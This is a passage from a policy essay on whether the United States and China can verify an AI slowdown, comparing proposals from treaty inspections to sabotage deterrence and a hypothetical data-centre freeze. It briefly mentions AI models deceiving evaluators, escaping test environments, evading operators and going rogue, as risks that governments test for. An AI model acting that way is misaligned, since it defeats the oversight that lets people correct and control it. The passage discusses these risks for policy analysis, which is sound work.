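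The conditions make sense for Anthropic, since a slowdown that let Chinese developers catch up would defeat part of its purpose. But under the same conditions, China would have to accept second place. Judging by Fearon's model, such a lopsided deal would be hard to enforce. Bessent saw no need for companies to wait for each other, saying that American laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to".

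The two countries also regulate different stages of development. Chinese rules mainly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. According to Zhao, officials can inspect such a company's training data and algorithms, and some checks come before launch. A model that a laboratory uses only internally may fall outside these rules, and publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service. An official Chinese framework identifies the risks of models deceiving their evaluators or escaping from test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance. China therefore has no close equivalent to exchange for an American proposal to place evaluators inside laboratories.

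### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, three days after the announcements with China, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

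These promises seem easier to check than most of the others. By January, anyone should be able to check whether a company has named an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor can see training runs, test unreleased models or publish criticism. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, which governments try to limit with professional standards and legal liability.

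The accord does not limit how much compute a company may use or which models it may train. It might still help a later agreement, because companies that keep good records for an auditor could show them to an inspector. But the Chinese government would have no reason to trust an auditor hired by an American company, so the auditor's work would need a further check that both governments accepted.

Companies' promises have one advantage over those between states, which is that companies answer to courts. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that publicly promises an audit and secretly skips it takes a legal risk. That risk is lower if the company openly changes its policy before breaking a promise, as Anthropic did.

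### How well companies kept earlier promises

Starting in July 2023, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models for dangers before release and to protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on their public conduct. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On protecting weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

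The commitment on weights scored lowest, but the researchers could score only what companies had made public. A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights, and it may have good reasons not to describe its defences. The scores therefore measure how far outsiders can confirm that companies kept their promises, which is what matters to a rival.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to publish policies stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Twenty companies eventually signed, including China's Zhipu and MiniMax. METR counted 12 companies that had published such policies by the end of 2025, but several of the policies let the company judge when it has reached a limit.

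Competition seems to weaken the promises that would stop a company from training. Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and OpenAI included it in its exceptions. This evidence comes from only two companies, and it doesn't show how either would behave under an agreement that also bound its rivals. Still, both companies' stated conditions suggest that they would find a shared limit easier to keep than a unilateral one.

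The governments' promises have hardly been tested. As of early December 2026, the Lima statement is two years old and the Shenzhen understanding about two weeks old. Neither government has yet had to choose between keeping one of these promises and gaining a large advantage. If one had broken a promise on military AI, the other would probably not know.

The record is also more likely to include breaches that someone announces. Anthropic's change of policy is well known because the company published the new text. If a company had kept its promise to pause but quietly raised the danger threshold for pausing, or chosen easier tests, outsiders might have believed the promise was never broken. The auditors due by the end of December could uncover this kind of change if companies let them see the tests and publish what they find.

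## Whether to sign an AI agreement before it can be checked

The United States and China have made promises about AI, but none of them limits compute or training. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that Trump and Xi could easily go much further. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times, quotes him telling Fortune, "This is like a one-page document." One page would leave little room for inspection procedures. The 1972 missile freeze had only eight articles, and the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over a term it didn't define.

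Researchers and former officials disagree about whether an AI agreement should wait until each side can check the other's compliance, and some oppose any agreement. Their views fall into roughly six positions, and several authors support more than one.

### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued in *AI Dialogue with China* in May 2026 that a limit restrains only the party that keeps it. A rival can leave openly, as Japan left the naval treaties, or stay and cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. Either way, the honest party has planned for years around a limit that its rival ignores. R Street thinks the danger is worse with AI because nothing about a model can be counted the way warship tonnage could, and a laboratory that breaks the rules looks just like one that keeps them. It wants Washington to keep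 talking to China and set up crisis channels, but to avoid any enforceable limit.

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, gives another reason to wait in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI and thinks tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then accept limits in return for modest American restraint, and keep to them for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating. For now, he thinks Beijing mainly sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up.

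R Street gives examples of states cheating on agreements and leaving them, but these don't show that the honest parties lost much, since neither Japan nor the Soviet Union gained a lasting advantage. R Street would have to show that a state would gain a lasting advantage by breaking an AI agreement. It also considers counting a model's parameters, but most proposals count chips, which are much easier to find.

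McGuire's plan conflicts with Fearon's finding that lopsided deals are harder to enforce. Better detection might make up for that, but McGuire doesn't explain how a stronger American model would find a hidden Chinese cluster.

### Building the checks into the treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the most detailed proposal for a verified halt. They work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. They would stop progress towards it until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Since the parties would not trust each other, the treaty includes checks from the start:

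- **Training.** The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
- **Chips.** Governments find existing AI chips, bring them under monitoring and track new ones as factories make them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets the smallest cluster covered at the equivalent of 16 H100s.
- **Research.** Members prohibit work that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.
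- **Control.** An executive council, at first only the United States and China, decides unanimously. The director of a technical body can change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency.
- **Enforcement.** Members use export controls and sanctions against countries that stay out, and disrupt the development of superintelligence if they have to.

If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one, so smaller clusters pose little risk to the treaty. But a thousand H100s would pass the upper threshold in a month, and satellites reliably find only sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, so the treaty would depend on finding the chips themselves.

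Some Chinese researchers also want verification before trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), who teaches at Tsinghua University, says of the usual advice to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards, "The logic is sound, but the order is wrong." Dong wants Chinese and American scientists to design tests that outsiders can repeat, along with tamper-evident records of what AI systems do. Dong also complains that American companies and institutions write the safety standards for American models, and that Washington uses the same vocabulary to justify shutting out competitors.

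Joint work has begun on a small scale. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) compare checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and judge that some are more mature than others. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system that reruns work from a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its test system and publish the failures.

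Insisting on verification first also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay could make monitoring harder as hardware spreads and AI speeds up its own development. They include a staged version of their treaty, so they don't reject starting with a smaller agreement. A government can also demand complete verification because it doesn't want the limit, as Nixon seems to have done with multiple-warhead missiles.

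Another weakness is that challenge inspections need the council's unanimous approval, so a state suspected of cheating could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. The rival state would then have to rely on its own intelligence gathering, which the treaty allows to continue.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the United States and China could check a slowdown now with ordinary methods. Under their plan, called whole-lab inspection, each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to code, internal messages, work logs and records of chip use. They could question employees and use AI to search the records, most of which companies already keep.

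Inspecting the jobs that use the most compute would allow rules that nobody could enforce by counting chips. Inspectors could see whether AI agents were designing their own successors, and check which skills a company was teaching a model in the later stages of training. The rules could also limit how long agents work on their own. To look for hidden laboratories, the governments would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips each side had declared.

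The inspectors would also see almost everything a rival might want to steal. Choussat and Khoja reply that much of this leaks anyway, because employees change jobs and post breakthroughs on internal chat, and states can bribe them or hack the company. That is a fair point about companies with weak security. But a spy usually gets only pieces, while an inspector could search the whole archive, and a company that discovers a leak can close it. The country that is ahead would also have more to reveal than its rival.

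Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors counted objects under covers that hid the design, whereas a laboratory's code is largely the design itself. Knowing how a cluster works also makes it easier to sabotage, which is a problem because Choussat and Khoja suggest sabotage as a fallback if either country refuses access.

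A slowdown could even make the secrets more valuable. A training method may be outdated within a year in a race but could stay useful for much longer if everyone slows down. The governments could limit the damage by showing inspectors only hardware and job logs, but they would then lose most of the rules on agents and training that make the plan attractive.

Whole-lab inspection therefore looks most plausible after a serious accident, when both governments might fear another accident more than losing secrets. Choussat and Khoja also expect the political will to come from a shock of this kind.

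### Each country acting for its own sake

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that binding agreements are possible now but thinks the two countries can make progress without them. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its own AI safer because it needs to, whatever the other did.

Talks would still be useful for exchanging methods, such as tests of whether a model can design a pathogen or evade its operators. Some safety methods also make models more capable, but Sheehan would share one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. Long technical conversations would also show each side whether the other had thought hard about a danger, even though American officials could not simply believe a Chinese assurance. Sheehan would not trade chips for safety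 measures, because a government that adopted them only as a concession would apply them half-heartedly.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, see the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model for AI agreements without verification. In their account, each government wanted human control for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. A promise like that needs no verification because neither side gives anything up in exchange for it.

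Self-interest gives a company less reason to slow down, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors. Researchers at Fudan University say this is why Anthropic wants any pause to be collective, verified and binding on laboratories in both countries. If the main danger is the pace of the race, parallel action would do little to reduce it. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

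### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states use threats to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. If one state tried, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres if necessary. Hendrycks and his co-authors called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the major powers.

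Deterrence is appealing because it works without anyone keeping a promise. The means of sabotage also exist. Choussat and Khoja mention poisoning a rival's training data, attacking key chip suppliers and damaging chips with something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges.

Deterrence also depends on detection, however. Jason Ross Arnold argued later in 2025 that a state can't threaten to stop a rival from reaching a dangerous capability unless it can see the rival approaching it, and that it might miss a breakthrough in algorithms. The state would need much of the same information as a party to a treaty, but would have to get it without the rival's help. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas sabotage would have to happen before the rival gained the capability, at a point nobody has defined. A false alarm could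 start a war. Bombing a data centre would also leave intact any copies of the weights kept elsewhere.

A defender of deterrence can answer that it needs only a good chance of discovery. A government that suspects its laboratories are full of spies can't count on keeping a project secret. The threat may also work better alongside an agreement, because each side would know from the agreed limit which actions the other would punish. Hendrycks seems to see no conflict between the threat and an agreement, since Choussat and Khoja thank him for suggesting whole-lab inspection.

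### Starting with limited steps

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five steps for the September talks:

1. Set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. Define which AI dangers would justify slowing development.
3. Start a regular working group on how to slow it.
4. Declare that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control.
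5. Have the two presidents issue a joint statement on the risk of losing control.

None of these steps limits AI development. The Democratic-leaning think tank argues that talking has few downsides and that the two governments should have workable options ready if human control begins to fail. It thinks publishing safety research might be worthwhile even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their open models safer.

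Other advocates also want to prepare for limits before agreeing to any. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes phasing in a dialogue with military and civilian branches. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, think each country has to fix its own reporting first. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents, and the main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want to use the dialogue with China to prepare for verification while extending the American lead.

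*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay from China Focus, argues for acting soon because only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work on frontier AI, so governments can still deal with them individually. By contrast, tariffs and export controls failed partly because trade involved tens of thousands of firms that could reroute their goods.

Continuations' blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* comes closest of these proposals to an early limit. It would cap the gigawatts of new data centres each country may build, but even this plan includes inspections. None of these proposals recommends signing a numerical limit first and working out how to check it afterwards.

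Chinese experts quoted on the subject are cautious. Before the September summit, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University was "not that optimistic" about anything beyond a statement of principles. Jiang expected each country to take some steps alone and perhaps share more information, but thought concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis".

The main risk of limited steps is that leaders take credit for them and do nothing more. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) criticised the September summit for offering ceremony instead of action, although the summit produced an incident channel much like the proposed red phone.

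### What divides them

Much of the disagreement is about how much a short lead matters. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and McGuire calls a lead of 18 to 24 months "an eternity in AI development". A government that believes this has little reason to give up its advantage. Continuations puts less value on a lead, because businesses need years to absorb what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues think winning a race to superintelligence would be a disaster for the winner too. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

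Fear of a shared disaster can partly replace verification. Suppose a state values restraint at 3 per period, a secret lead at 9 if all goes well, and a disaster at 0. Even if it could never be caught, it would prefer restraint if it thought the chance that seeking the lead would end in disaster was above two in three. If it valued a disaster at −21, a chance above one in five would be enough.

Washington and Beijing may not fear the same accidents. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese officials at the 2024 talks in Geneva dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought they saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. MacCarthy and Schonander offer a simpler explanation, which is that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing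 sent diplomats. By May 2026, Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had alarmed both governments.

The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably fears a rogue American model more than a Chinese one. That would give China a reason to want American restraint, but not necessarily a reason to restrain itself.

McGuire believes a shared crisis matters, because Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis. His claim that their nuclear talks had achieved nothing before then is too strong, since both had signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions there, in 1959. Waiting for a crisis is also dangerous. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview from October 2026, Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI predicts that Trump and Xi will negotiate a halt only after an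 AI disaster that kills people. He adds that the technology to verify a halt doesn't exist yet.

Assumptions about how soon a breach would be noticed also differ. R Street expects that some breaches might never be noticed, while Choussat and Khoja expect inspectors to notice them quickly. These views are partly compatible, because R Street is considering a treaty without inspectors in the building.

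R Street and the Center for American Progress largely agree that a weak agreement could lead to a stronger one, which R Street fears and the Center hopes for. Arms control has examples for and against this. The 1972 freeze led to SALT II, which closed some of the freeze's gaps. The 1963 test ban ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but the United States kept testing underground for nearly three more decades.

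### A six-month freeze on new data centres

Suppose the United States and China agree not to start any data centre above 10 megawatts for six months, and monitor each other only by satellite. The freeze lapses unless both renew it.

An agreement not to start new data centers would hardly affect the supply of compute at first. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical building times of 12 to 18 months, so sites already under construction would keep opening for at least a year. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* describes the same weakness in local American bans. If the two governments also stopped work on unfinished sites, the effect would be immediate. Nearly six gigawatts of data center capacity came online worldwide in 2025. At that rate, six months without new capacity would hold back about three gigawatts, enough for roughly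 three million H100s.

Long building times make a breach easier to tolerate. If one state broke ground on the first day of the freeze and its rival noticed only at the renewal date, the site would still be six to twelve months from opening. The rival could then start building and would finish about six months after the first state. This is acceptable unless a six-month lead at the new sites would be decisive. Satellites would miss faster chips installed in existing buildings and might miss several sites just under 10 megawatts. Both sides would also have reason to break ground on as many sites as possible before the freeze began, much as governments rushed to carry out nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium.

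American politics could help or hurt the chances of an agreement. Brookings counts at least 15 states that have considered pausing data centre construction and at least 100 localities that have approved pauses. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt construction nationwide until Congress passed safeguards on AI. If Beijing expected Washington to restrict building anyway, it would have less reason to offer anything in return. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres.

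None of the authors has assessed this exact freeze, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Likely prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Talk but sign nothing (R Street, McGuire) | China upgrades existing sites unseen while the United States holds back | China leaves planned sites unbuilt and does not expand elsewhere |
| Build in the checks (Scher and colleagues) | Existing chips and better algorithms keep AI advancing | Progress slows sharply although nobody monitors the chips |
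| Inspect laboratories (Choussat and Khoja) | Suspicion about work inside existing buildings threatens renewal | Both sides renew repeatedly without asking for access |
| Act in parallel (Sheehan) | Talks turn into bargaining, and each side complies only while it suits it | A government gives up sites it clearly wants in order to keep the deal |
| Threaten sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The freeze holds if each side could disable the other's new sites | It holds although neither side could do so |
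| Start with limited steps (Center for American Progress, Continuations) | Renewals make it easier to add inspections and tighter limits | Renewals continue for years without either |

The first renewal would provide little evidence for or against most of these predictions. China would look the same from above whether it had stopped expanding or was secretly upgrading its buildings. A new building site would be strong evidence of bad faith, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence of good faith, because neither country would lose any computing power by complying during the first year. The decision to renew would be harder in the second or third year, when the data centres they had not started would otherwise have begun to open.
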